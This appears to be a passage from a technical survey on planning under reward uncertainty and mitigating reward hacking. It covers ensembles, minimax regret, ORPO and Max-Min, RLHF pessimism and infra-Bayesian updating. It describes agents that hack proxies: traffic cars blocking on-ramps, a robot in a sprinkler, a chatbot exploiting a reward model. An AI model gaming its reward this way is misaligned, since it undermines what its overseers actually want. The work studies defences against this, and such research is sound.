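The candidate rewards in their experiments came from an ensemble, a group of neural networks trained on the same data from different random starting settings. The networks' outputs tend to be similar on familiar inputs and to differ on unfamiliar ones. The agent then has to act in unfamiliar situations without further reward.

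In the first task, the agent sees a handwritten digit and gets a reward of 1 for choosing the matching action. An eleventh action, asking for help, always gives a reward of 0.25. After training, the agent sees pictures of clothes or handwritten letters, so no digit is correct. A policy that follows a single network asks for help with less than 2 percent of the clothes. The 1-of-20 policy asks for help with 29 percent of the clothes, but only a few percent of the letters. All the policies still get at least 96.9 percent of the digits right.

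When Mohammedalamen and colleagues optimised a separate policy for each picture, the 1-of-20 policy asked for help with 89 percent of the clothes and 68 percent of the letters. The letters for which it didn't ask mostly looked like digits, such as "o" and "s". The difference between optimising one policy for all the pictures and a separate policy for each is similar to the difference between a fixed and a stepwise worst case. With one policy, the algorithm picks the networks that are worst for it across all the pictures together. With separate policies, it can pick different networks for each picture, so the same values of $k$ and $N$ can produce very different amounts of caution.

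Other tasks made the cautious action less obvious. In one, the policy couldn't ask for help, and choosing a higher digit brought a higher reward when correct but a larger penalty when wrong. The more robust policies chose lower digits for unfamiliar pictures. In another, help was only sometimes available, and asking for it at other times was the worst possible choice. The robust policies asked for help much more often than the others when it was available, and never when it wasn't.

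The last task was a driving game on a small grid. During training, obstacles appeared only beside the road, and driving fast earned high reward. When obstacles then appeared on the road, the policies that optimised average reward kept driving at almost full speed. The more robust policies slowed down, hit fewer obstacles, and hit them at lower speeds. They slowed down because some networks in the ensemble had generalised the penalty for hitting an obstacle beside the road to obstacles on it, and the worst-case average gave those networks more weight, so slowing down did not have to be specified in advance as the cautious choice.

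The method depends on this kind of disagreement, so it offers no protection if all the networks make the same mistake. It also needs enough data. In a version of the first task with noisy rewards and only 1 percent of the training pictures, lowering $k/N$ no longer made the agent ask for help, because the networks hadn't learned that asking reliably gives a good reward. With 10 percent of the pictures, the effect returned and was stronger than with the full set.

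The algorithm also stores a separate set of action probabilities for every state and computes each return exactly, which limits it to small problems. Methods that train large networks directly against proxy rewards avoid this limit but lack the same guarantee. Since the unfamiliar situations have no official reward, the experiments show that the agents' behavior looks cautious but don't measure how much reward they would have received.

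### Preparing a few policies instead of one

All these methods produce a single policy that has to cope with every candidate. Sometimes the planner will learn which candidate is correct just before the task starts, but people have to test or approve its policies well before that. Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, ask which $k$ policies to prepare in that case. The aim is to minimise the largest regret when the agent uses the best prepared policy for whichever candidate turns out to be correct:

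$$\min_{\pi_1,\dots,\pi_k}\ \max_i\ \min_{j}\ \left[V_i^* - R(\pi_j, r_i)\right]$$

Here $k$ is the number of policies, no longer the number of worst samples. If the delivery robot can prepare only one deterministic policy, the best choice is the detour, with a largest regret of 5. The best pair is the detour and waiting, with a largest regret of 4, which occurs under A. If the robot can prepare all three policies, the regret is zero.

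Lutz and colleagues consider only deterministic policies that depend on the current state. With a policy that has memory, an agent could identify the correct model from its observations and then switch behaviour, so one policy could act as several. They prove that the problem is NP-hard even when $k = 1$. Their proof uses models with different transitions, but the left-or-right example shows that finding the best deterministic policy is also hard when the candidates differ only in reward.

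Their algorithm, KAPS, searches over ways to divide the candidate reward functions into groups and over the policy each group shares. It fixes some actions, then calculates how well the agent could do under each candidate if it could choose the remaining actions separately for that candidate. If the regret under this optimistic assumption is worse than that of the best solution found so far, KAPS discards every policy with those fixed actions.

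In tests with a single policy and a five-minute limit, KAPS found the lowest regret on 11 of 13 problems. It proved its answer optimal on nine, compared with three for the exact mixed-integer program from Ahmed, Varakantham and colleagues' *Regret based Robust Solutions for Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*. Adding a second policy reduced the largest regret more than any later addition, and eliminated it on two kinds of problem. The second policy doesn't always help most, though. For the delivery robot, it removes 1 point of regret and the third policy removes the other 4.

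The test most relevant to reward uncertainty is a maintenance problem in which the costs of labour and materials are uncertain. The largest version has 501 states and 18 candidates, and KAPS solved it for one policy in 9 seconds. Planning for the average of the candidates took less than a second and gave a largest regret of 63.3, compared with the optimal 59.9. On the smallest version, the gap was slightly smaller in relative terms, at 580 against 555. Planning for the average did much worse on the Taxi problem, which models unreliable passengers, with a largest regret of 35.4 against 12.5.

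For the maintenance problem, a linear program with about 2,000 unknowns would find the best randomised policy. The harder search is worthwhile only if the people using the system want a deterministic policy, or several policies to choose from. *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that when the candidates differ in their transitions, even confirming a bound on one policy's regret over a continuous set of transition probabilities can be computationally hard. The same check is easy when the candidates share dynamics and the list of rewards is finite.

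## Plan from an imperfect proxy or a learned reward model

Designers often have one proxy reward and a reference policy instead of a list of candidate rewards. The reference policy is a known and acceptable way of doing the task, such as ordinary human driving. If designers assume that the hidden reward resembles the proxy in the states the reference policy visits, they get a set of candidate rewards, and a short formula gives the worst case over that set. Developers of language models face a similar problem, because the reward they train on is a model of people's judgements.

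### Proxies that work until someone optimises them

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan describe a simulated motorway on which a few self-driving cars help regulate traffic. The designer wants short commutes and uses average speed as the proxy. With ordinary drivers, the two are correlated. But cars trained to maximise average speed learn to block the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flows freely while drivers on the ramps wait indefinitely.

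To make this precise, let $\pi_0$ be the reference policy, and let $d^{\pi}(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\mu^{\pi}(s,a)$ be the share of its discounted time that a policy $\pi$ spends on each state-action pair. Shift and rescale the proxy so that it has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the reference policy's visits, and call the result $x(s,a)$. Do the same to the hidden reward to get $y(s,a)$. The correlation between them is

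$$\rho = \mathbb{E}_0[x\,y]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_0$ is an average over the reference policy's visits. Laidlaw and colleagues require $\rho$ to be positive. They say that reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less hidden reward than the reference policy does.

Requiring a positive correlation excludes rewards that nobody would offer as a proxy, such as the negative of the hidden reward. The comparison with the reference policy means that a mediocre result counts as hacking only if the designer would have done better to keep that policy.

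The definition does not limit how much the two rewards can differ at pairs that the reference policy never visits. In the motorway example, human drivers hardly ever stop for good on an on-ramp, so the rewards for doing so barely affect a correlation measured in ordinary traffic.

### Penalising unfamiliar behaviour

Let $\bar x$ be the average of $x$ over the visits of a new policy $\pi$, and $\bar y$ the average of $y$. These are the new policy's gains over the reference policy on the proxy and on the hidden reward, in standard deviations. The planner can compute $\bar x$ but not $\bar y$. It can also compute how far the new policy's behaviour departs from the reference policy's, using the chi-squared divergence:

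$$\chi^2 = \sum_{s,a} \frac{\left(d^{\pi}(s,a) - d^{\pi_0}(s,a)\right)^2}{d^{\pi_0}(s,a)}$$

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

$$\bar y \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\bar x - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

as long as the new policy visits only pairs that the reference policy also visits. Their method, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), therefore maximises the proxy return minus a penalty proportional to $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. The weaker the correlation, the larger the penalty.

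Developers of language models usually apply a different penalty, the KL divergence between the two policies' action probabilities in each state. This penalty can be small even when the agent ends up in very different states. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gives slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step has similar action probabilities, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues show that almost none of the penalties based only on action probabilities can guarantee a minimum hidden reward.

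KL divergence also penalises rare behaviour less than chi-squared divergence does. If a policy spends 1 percent of its time on pairs that it visits 1,000 times as often as the reference policy, those pairs add about 10 to the chi-squared divergence between the occupancy measures but only 0.07 to the KL divergence.

The experiments cover the motorway, the insulin task and three others. In a pandemic simulation, the agent sets lockdown levels, and the proxy leaves out political cost. In a gridworld, a robot waters tomatoes, and the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler from which every tomato looks watered. In the fifth task, a chatbot is trained on a small reward model, and a larger one serves as the hidden reward. The table gives the median hidden reward over five runs.

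| Task | Reference policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on occupancy | Trained on the hidden reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |

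Without a penalty, every policy hacked its proxy. The occupancy penalty prevented this in all five tasks. In the traffic and glucose tasks, it also closed about 85 percent of the gap between the reference policy and a policy trained on the hidden reward. It closed only 11 percent in the pandemic task, probably because the proxy omits political cost, so the planner can't learn to avoid it.

For each method, these results use the penalty strength that scored best on the hidden reward. A designer who could measure the hidden reward for many trained policies would have less need for a proxy.

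### The worst reward with a given correlation

ORPO plans with one reward and a penalty. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng) instead treats every reward function whose correlation with the proxy is $\rho$ as a candidate, and looks for the maximin policy over this infinite set. The worst case for a given policy has an exact formula, which they derive with Lagrange multipliers, though splitting each quantity into two parts gives the same answer.

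1. Let $L = d^{\pi}/d^{\pi_0}$ be the ratio of the new policy's visits to the reference policy's. The gain in hidden reward is $\bar y = \mathbb{E}_0[L\,y]$. Since $y$ has mean 0 under the reference policy, this equals $\mathbb{E}_0[(L-1)\,y]$.
2. Split the hidden reward into the part that the proxy predicts and a remainder: $y = \rho\,x + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;e$. Here $e$ has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and is uncorrelated with $x$. Every such $e$ gives a candidate, so the worst candidate is the one with the worst $e$.
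3. Split the change in behaviour in the same way: $L - 1 = \bar x\,x + w$, where $w$ is the part of the change that is uncorrelated with the proxy. The average of $(L-1)^2$ is $\chi^2$, so the average of $w^2$ is $\chi^2 - \bar x^2$.
4. Multiply the two expressions and average. The cross terms vanish, leaving $\bar y = \rho\,\bar x + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;\mathbb{E}_0[e\,w]$.
5. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $\mathbb{E}_0[e\,w]$ is at least $-\sqrt{\chi^2 - \bar x^2}$. It reaches this value when $e$ is $-w$, rescaled to have standard deviation 1.

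The lowest possible gain is therefore

$$\min \bar y = \rho\,\bar x - \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - \bar x^2}$$

Under the worst candidate reward function, the policy's score rises with its proxy reward in proportion to the correlation, and falls with every change in behaviour that the proxy doesn't account for.

Suppose the correlation is 0.6 and a policy gains one standard deviation on the proxy. If $\chi^2 = 3$, the policy's guaranteed gain is $0.6 - 0.8\sqrt{2} \approx -0.53$, so it might be worse than the reference policy. With the same proxy gain and $\chi^2 = 1.25$, the guaranteed gain is $0.6 - 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.20$, so the policy beats the reference policy under every candidate. The guaranteed gain changes sign at a $\chi^2$ of about 1.56.

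ORPO's bound gives −0.64 and 0.18 for the same two policies. It never exceeds the exact value, but algebra shows that both are positive exactly when $\bar x > \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\chi^2}$, so the two formulas certify the same policies as improvements. They can still rank those policies differently. For example, a third policy with $\bar x = 0.4$ and $\chi^2 = 0.16$ has an exact guarantee of 0.24 but an ORPO bound of 0.13, so it ranks above the policy with $\chi^2 = 1.25$ under the exact formula and below it under ORPO's bound.

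Both formulas set the reference policy's return to zero under every candidate, which favours that policy, as it did for the delivery robot. If the new policy visits a pair that the reference policy never visits, the worst case has no lower limit, because the correlation doesn't constrain the reward there.

### When a real improvement earns no guarantee

A robot starts in a hall two times out of three, where it can go left or right, and otherwise in a store room, where it can only wait. It makes one choice and the task ends. In the hall, the reference policy tosses a coin, and a new policy always goes left. (This is a simplified case of an example that Laidlaw and colleagues use in a proof.)

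| | Reference policy's visits | New policy's visits | Proxy | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall, left | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Hall, right | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Store room, wait | 1/3 | 1/3 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

Apart from scale and zero point, these are the only two rewards whose correlation with the proxy is exactly 0.5. Always going left raises the proxy return. It also raises the hidden reward's return by 0.82 standard deviations if candidate 1 is the hidden reward, but lowers it by 0.41 if candidate 2 is. Its guarantee is therefore −0.41, and the maximin policy is to keep tossing the coin.

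The proxy correlates with candidate 2 partly because both give the store room a low reward. This agreement counts towards $\rho$ but doesn't help the robot, which can't choose whether to start there. A correlation measured only over differences that the agent can influence would be more informative.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that cases like this exist for every correlation between 0 and 1. For each correlation, there is an MDP in which a policy improves both rewards without visiting anything new, but ORPO's bound can't rise above zero. The exact formula is positive only when ORPO's bound is, so it can't certify an improvement there either.

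Knowing more about the reward can improve the guarantee. Liu and colleagues also study a linear version, in which every candidate is a weighted sum of known features with nonnegative weights. If the robot's designer knows that going left is never worse than going right, candidate 2 drops out, and the guarantee for always going left rises from −0.41 to 0.82. The linear version has no equally simple formula, so the planner has to solve numerically for the worst weights during training. The designer can read those weights to see which features the policy is neglecting.

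### Max-Min and ORPO on the same five tasks

Liu and colleagues trained policies with their Max-Min method and its linear version on the five tasks above, again with five runs each, and compared them with ORPO. All these methods need the ratio $L$, which is hard to compute in large environments. In the chatbot task, $L$ follows from the response probabilities, and in small discrete tasks, counting visits is enough. For other tasks, the usual approach is to train a discriminator, a neural network that learns to tell the new policy's visits from the reference policy's.

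In the original ORPO code, the discriminator got only a few updates per round, and its loss in the traffic task stayed at about 1.4, the same as random guessing ($2\ln 2$). With more training, the loss fell below 0.2. The comparison therefore includes ORPO*, which is ORPO with a properly trained discriminator. The hidden rewards were as follows.

| Task | Reference policy | ORPO | ORPO* | Max-Min | Linear Max-Min |
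|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −799 | −750 | −675 |
| Pandemic | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.1 | −11.0 | −9.9 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.3 | −48.2 | not run |
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 7.96 | 8.24 | not run |
| Chatbot | 15.97 | 16.51 | not run | 16.32 | not run |

Max-Min isn't clearly better than ORPO on hidden reward. It did better in the pandemic and glucose tasks and worse in the other three. ORPO got the best result in the traffic task even though its discriminator had learned almost nothing, so an accurate occupancy penalty can't explain much of its success there.

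The main claim for Max-Min concerns the worst case over the candidate set, where its advantage looks enormous:

| Task | Correlation | ORPO | ORPO* | Max-Min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.3 | −19,600 | −13,500 | −268 |
| Pandemic | 0.7 | −5,310,000 | −4,460,000 | −63 |
| Glucose | 0.9 | −27.5 | −8.8 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 0.4 | −1.51 | −1.09 | −1.37 |
| Chatbot | 0.4 | −1.84 | not run | −0.10 |

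These scores are normalised as in the formula, so the reference policy would score 0. Every score in the table is negative, so keeping the reference policy would have been better in all five tasks by the criterion that Max-Min is meant to maximise. In the traffic, pandemic and glucose tasks, training started from a copy of the reference policy, so the score began near 0 and then fell. The trained policies earned more hidden reward than the reference policy, but the guarantee doesn't explain this gain.

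The comparison also favours Max-Min because it uses the candidate set that Max-Min trained on. ORPO optimises a different formula and would be expected to lose, but ORPO* still won in the tomato task.

The scores leave out visits to state-action pairs that the reference policy never visits, where the worst case would be unlimited. This probably helps ORPO, which made more such visits in the traffic and tomato tasks. Including them in the tomato scores would put Max-Min ahead of ORPO* only if the reward for those pairs could be about 13,500 standard deviations below average. In the pandemic and glucose tasks, the discriminator detected no such visits for any method, though it may have missed some.

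Only the linear version, Linear Max-Min, gives positive guarantees. Its policy's worst score over all non-negative weights on the proxy's own features was 0.20 in the traffic task and 0.65 in the pandemic task. When Liu and colleagues used the hidden reward's features instead, these scores fell to −0.12 and −0.17. In the pandemic task, the worst weights were then largest on political cost, which the proxy leaves out. As with the flight assistant that had no feature for changing planes, the guarantee fails when it covers the wrong features.

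A fairer test scored each policy on 1,000 random sets of weights at each level of correlation. This measures average performance over the candidates, much as a Bayesian with a flat prior would. Max-Min had the highest average and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations in both the traffic and pandemic tasks, although the linear version did best at some levels. These results are better evidence for the method than the worst-case scores.

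### Choosing the correlation

A designer who can't see the hidden reward doesn't know $\rho$. Liu and colleagues tried nine values, from 0.1 to 0.9, and say they kept the one whose policy had the best worst-case return. This method doesn't use the hidden reward, but each value of $\rho$ defines a different set of candidate rewards. If a policy beats the reference policy on the proxy, raising $\rho$ improves its worst-case return simply by making the candidates less unfavorable to it.

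They don't seem to have followed the rule in the tomato task. They reported the policy trained with a correlation of 0.4, which had a worst-case score of −1.37, although the policy trained with 0.2 had a better one, −0.72. The reported policy had the highest hidden reward of the nine. It also visited unfamiliar pairs far less often, which would be a legitimate reason to prefer it.

The choice matters a great deal:

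| Task | Reference policy | Best Max-Min result | Worst Max-Min result | Correlations at which Max-Min beat the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −733 | −1,428 | 0.3 and 0.4 |
| Pandemic | −12.0 | −11.0 | −19.3 | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −79.7 | −33.3 | −169.3 | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 8.24 | 0.13 | 0.2 to 0.6 |

Max-Min earned less hidden reward than the reference policy in 23 of the 36 cases, which is reward hacking under the definition Max-Min was designed to address. ORPO, with penalties set to match the same correlations, did worse than the reference policy in 21 of the 36.

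Liu and colleagues attribute the poor results at low correlations to excessive caution, but caution can't fully explain them. A planner that gave the proxy very little weight should copy the reference policy, so its reward shouldn't be much lower than that policy's. More likely, training failed to find the policy the formula specifies, perhaps because its estimates of $L$ were poor.

If people can score a sample of the reference policy's steps by what they really want, the designer can estimate $\rho$ directly. With 100 independent steps and a sample correlation of 0.6, the usual 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.46 to 0.71. If $\rho$ is 0.46, the guarantee of 0.20 from the earlier example falls to about 0.01. Liu and colleagues also suggest minimising the largest regret over all possible values of $\rho$, but leave this to future work.

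### Pessimism about a learned reward

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to predict which one they will prefer. Developers then train a language model to write responses that score highly. The prompt is the state, the response is the action, and the task usually ends after one response. When there is only one step, penalties on occupancy and on action probabilities are equivalent. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two penalties to differ as developers train language models on longer conversations and tool use.

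In a common model of pairwise comparisons, response A beats response B with probability $1/(1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)})$, where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are their rewards. The reward functions that make the observed choices reasonably likely form a confidence set. A pessimistic planner applies maximin to this set, choosing the policy with the highest worst-case value.

Suppose people compare two new responses, A and B, with a standard one. They prefer A in 65 of 100 comparisons and B in 4 of 5. The best estimates of the rewards, relative to the standard response, are 0.62 for A and 1.39 for B, so a planner that maximizes estimated reward chooses B. But the approximate 95 percent intervals start at 0.21 for A and −0.81 for B, so the pessimistic planner, which compares these lower bounds, chooses A.

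A Bayesian planner might still choose B. If its prior for each reward is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its posterior means are about 0.60 for A and 0.72 for B. B's short record lowers its estimate, but not below A's.

Like demonstrations, comparisons leave the reward's zero point undetermined. Pessimism therefore needs a fixed one, which the standard response provides in this example.

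The chi-squared penalty is also linked to pessimism. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang et al., 2024) proposes the penalty for learning from preferences, and Laidlaw and colleagues describe that work as mainly theoretical. In Laidlaw and colleagues' own chatbot experiment, the chi-squared penalty gave a slightly higher hidden reward than KL (16.94 against 16.81), and results varied less between runs.

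### Ensembles and the errors their members share

For a large neural network, a confidence set is too complicated to search, so developers can instead train an ensemble of reward models and treat its members as a short list of candidates. The score for a response can be the lowest of the models' scores, or their mean minus a penalty for their variance. Both rules produce caution where the models disagree, as did the k-of-N method that made a driving agent slow down for unfamiliar obstacles.

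Suppose five reward models score three answers to the same question:

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus variance | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 3.0, 3.1, 2.9, 3.0, 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 3 |
| Garbled | 9, 1, 4, 2, 5 | 4.2 | 1 | −3.6 | 0 |
| Padded | 4.1, 3.9, 4.0, 4.0, 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 2 |

The mean selects the garbled answer because one model greatly overrates it. Both cautious rules avoid that mistake but select the padded answer, because all five models overrate padding, which leaves no disagreement to detect.

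Coste and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, found that using the lowest score in an ensemble, or penalising variance among its members' scores, reduced the harm from optimising a learned reward too hard. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles helped more when their members differed in their initial training on text, and not only in their later training on preferences. Even these ensembles didn't eliminate reward hacking, because their members made similar errors. Adding members trained on the same comparisons doesn't correct a bias in those comparisons.

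The lowest score in an ensemble is also a weaker form of pessimism than the lowest reward in a confidence set. Each model is trained to fit the data well, so the ensemble may not include the most damaging reward function that the data allow. Taking the minimum separately for each response can also combine the errors of several models, just as a stepwise worst case combines several candidate reward functions.

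The more recent comparison by Liu and colleagues includes an ensemble that averages the scores of five small reward models, all started from the same pretrained network. Training on this average raised the hidden reward by 0.15 over the reference policy, compared with 0.35 for Max-Min and 0.54 for ORPO, each trained on a single reward model. The ensemble method also ended with the highest proxy reward of the three. Liu and colleagues conclude that ensembles alone are not enough to mitigate reward hacking effectively. Their result fits the earlier findings, but it is a weak test because it uses the least diverse kind of ensemble and averaging ignores disagreement among the models. Pessimism over an ensemble might have done better, as might adding an occupancy penalty, which they say would be easy.

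The hidden reward in these chatbot experiments is itself a learned model, with 8 billion parameters. Laidlaw and colleagues did not train a policy directly on this larger reward model because they found that it could also be hacked with enough optimisation. A method that scores well has avoided errors specific to the small reward model, but it may still exploit errors that both models share.

### Correcting the proxy where a planner would exploit it

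Penalties and pessimism leave the proxy unchanged, but a developer can also improve it, focusing on the errors that a planner would exploit. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) develop this idea for simulators of the world in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*. In their two-player game, one player looks for the policy whose return in the simulator differs most from its real return, and the other adjusts the simulator to reduce that difference. They argue that the same approach applies to reward hacking in learning from human feedback.

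With shared dynamics, the argument is short. If $\hat r$ is the learned reward and $r$ the hidden one, a policy's return under $\hat r$ is too high by

$$R(\pi,\hat r) - R(\pi, r) = \sum_{s,a}\mu^{\pi}(s,a)\left(\hat r(s,a) - r(s,a)\right)$$

Finding the policy whose return the learned reward $\hat r$ overestimates most is an ordinary planning problem, with the error $\hat r - r$ as the reward, where $r$ is the hidden reward. If the estimated return of every policy is within $\varepsilon$ of its true return, the best policy under $\hat r$ has a regret of at most $2\varepsilon$ under $r$.

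In the boat race, a search like this would find the boat circling in the lagoon. People could then mark that behaviour as worthless, and the reward model would learn from it. The problem would barely affect the average error over typical races, since few boats spend their time in the lagoon.

The experiments by Dann and colleagues concern simulators, and on control tasks their method cut the prediction error by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2 in the regions that matter most for planning. A simulator's developer can measure such errors by trying the policy in the real world and recording what happens. The error in a reward model is harder to measure because the hidden reward can't be recorded. The developer has to ask people to judge the behaviour, and the search can't find an error in the reward model if those people make the same error.

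## Revise the candidate set as evidence arrives

A person's answers can shrink the set of candidate rewards, as Alice's did when she compared flights, but watching transitions can't. Evidence that makes some candidates more likely without ruling any out is harder to combine with maximin, and the obvious way to combine them can make an agent abandon a good plan halfway through.

### Asking about one reward at a time

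Regan and Boutilier start with an upper and a lower bound on the reward for every state-action pair. They then ask whether one of these rewards is at least a given number, which they call a bound query. They choose the midpoint between that reward's bounds, so either answer halves the interval.

People find it easier to answer a yes-or-no question than to name an exact reward, and a standard gamble lets them answer without judging a number. Suppose the reward for crossing the delivery robot's unfamiliar surface is between −20 and 10. To find out whether crossing is worth at least −5, the robot can ask its owner to choose between crossing and a coin toss. The coin toss leads to an outcome worth 10 or an outcome worth −20, so it is worth −5 on average.

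The planner also has to choose which reward to ask about. One simple rule, "halve largest gap", picks the reward with the widest interval. Another, "current solution", uses the policy with the smallest maximum regret and the policy that beats it by the most in its worst case. It multiplies the width of each reward's interval by how often either policy visits that state-action pair, and asks about the pair with the largest product. Learning the reward of a pair that neither policy visits can't change the regret between them.

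Suppose the delivery robot has a single decision to make, chooses deterministically, and knows only these bounds:

| Action | Lowest reward | Highest reward | Gap | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | −20 | 10 | 30 | 26 |
| Detour | −5 | 6 | 11 | 15 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Break through a fence | −100 | −20 | 80 | 110 |

If the robot halves the largest gap, its first two questions are about the fence, even though waiting is always better than breaking through it. Under the current-solution rule, the robot starts from its current plan, which is to wait. Its regret would be largest if crossing were the better choice, so it asks whether crossing is worth at least −5.

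If the owner says no, crossing is worse than waiting, and the robot switches to the detour, with a largest regret of 5. It then asks whether the detour is worth at least 0.5. If so, the detour is the best action under every remaining reward. If not, waiting is at most 0.5 worse than the best action. Two questions have reduced the largest regret from 10 to 0.5 or less, and the robot still knows very little about the fence. (If the owner says yes to the first question, the largest regret stays at 10, and the robot asks about crossing again.)

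Regan and Boutilier tested these rules on 20 random MDPs, each with 10 states and 5 actions, which gives 50 unknown rewards. A simulated user answered questions based on the true reward. With the current-solution rule, the planner found a nearly optimal policy after fewer than 50 questions. On average, it needed fewer than 100 to prove that its policy was optimal.

The current-solution rule reduced regret faster than halving the largest gap did, although it left more of the reward function uncertain. By the end, the total length of the intervals was still 67.8 percent of its starting value under the current-solution rule, compared with 15.6 percent when the largest gap was halved. The current-solution rule selected no questions about most state-action pairs and up to eight about a few important ones.

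They also compared minimax regret with maximin as a guide to choosing questions. After the first few questions, the minimax regret planner had a better worst-case return than the maximin planners, which maximise worst-case return directly. The benefit of its more useful questions outweighed the difference in objective. The maximin version of the current-solution rule uses only the maximin policy's own visits, so it ignores rewards that might make another policy better.

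The difference was larger in a task about allocating three units of computing resource between two servers as demand changes. The task has 900 state-action pairs, and a server has to run a long optimisation and simulation to answer each question. Regret was almost zero after 200 questions. The minimax regret planner's questions had covered only 12 percent of the pairs, compared with 68 percent for the maximin planner's.

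These experiments assume that every answer is correct. A wrong answer can remove the true reward from the candidate set, and no later answer will restore it. Suppose crossing is worth 10 and the detour 6. If the owner wrongly answers no to the first question and correctly answers yes to the next, the robot will be certain that the detour has no regret, when its actual regret is 4. A Bayesian planner that allows for mistakes would lower the probability that crossing is good without setting it to zero. Regan and Boutilier leave noisy answers to future work. Their questions also don't stop people from confusing a reward with the value of what it leads to.

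### When updating each hypothesis reverses the plan

If answers can be noisy, the planner needs probabilities again. A planner that doesn't trust any single prior can use a set of priors, as in Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule. The seemingly natural way to handle new evidence, updating each prior by Bayes' rule and then applying maximin to the results, can go wrong, as an example with an urn shows.

The urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball. If it is yellow, the agent wins 1 whatever it does. If it isn't, the agent is told "not yellow" and then bets on red or black, winning 1 if the bet is correct.

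If the agent plans before the draw to bet on black, it wins if the ball is black or yellow, which has probability 60/90 however those 60 balls are split between the two colors. If it plans to bet on red, it wins if the ball is red or yellow. There may be no yellow balls, so its worst-case probability of winning is 30/90. A maximin agent therefore plans to bet on black.

Now the agent hears "not yellow". If the urn contains $k$ black balls, Bayes' rule gives

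$$\Pr(\text{red} \mid \text{not yellow}) = \frac{30}{30+k}, \qquad \Pr(\text{black} \mid \text{not yellow}) = \frac{k}{30+k}$$

The worst case for red is $k = 60$, which gives 1/3. The worst case for black is $k = 0$, which gives 0. So the agent bets on red, against its own plan. (If it can toss a coin to choose the colour, it will do that, which isn't the plan either.)

This is called dynamic inconsistency. An agent that behaves this way wins on red or yellow, so its guarantee before the draw is 1/3 instead of 2/3. It loses the difference by reacting to "not yellow", which it knew in advance it might hear.

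The trouble comes from the case $k = 0$, where 60 of the 90 balls are yellow, so the agent would probably have won without betting. Before the draw, those likely wins make up for the fact that black can't win. After the news, updating by Bayes' rule removes those wins, but black still can't win.

A Bayesian agent with a single prior doesn't have this problem. If it expects $m$ black balls on average, its plan depends on whether $m/90$ is more than $30/90$. After the news, it divides both numbers by the probability of "not yellow", which doesn't change which one is larger.

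The colours can also stand for candidate rewards. Suppose a robot has to leave a parcel at the front or back door. Its owner wants the front door with probability 1/3. Otherwise the owner wants the back door or doesn't care, with unknown probabilities. If the owner says that the door matters, the robot learns the equivalent of "not yellow". Before hearing this, it had planned to use the back door in that case, but after updating each prior, it chooses the front door.

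An agent avoids the problem if it makes a complete plan at the start and sticks to it. The linear programs for maximin produce such plans. But an agent often can't plan for every possible message in advance, so it has to replan, and then it needs an update that agrees with its original plan.

### Keeping the value of what did not happen

Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning and decision-making for agents whose hypotheses describe the world only partly. Alexander Appel and Vanessa Kosoy (posting as Diffractor and Vanessa) set out its basic ideas in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020). They fix the problem in the urn example by having each hypothesis include how much the agent would have earned on the branches that didn't happen.

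Aryal, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, give a version for problems with finitely many outcomes. A hypothesis is no longer just a probability distribution $\mu$. It is a pair $(\lambda\mu, b)$, where the scale $\lambda$ says how much weight the distribution still carries, and the offset $b$ is a fixed amount of value. It assigns a return function $f$ the value

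$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[f] + b$$

The agent judges each policy by the lowest value any hypothesis in its set assigns to that policy. At the start, every hypothesis has $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 0$, so this is ordinary maximin over a set of distributions.

When the agent makes an observation, each hypothesis changes as follows:

$$(\lambda\mu,\; b) \;\mapsto\; \big(\lambda\,\mu L,\;\; b + \lambda\,\mu((1-L)\,g)\big)$$

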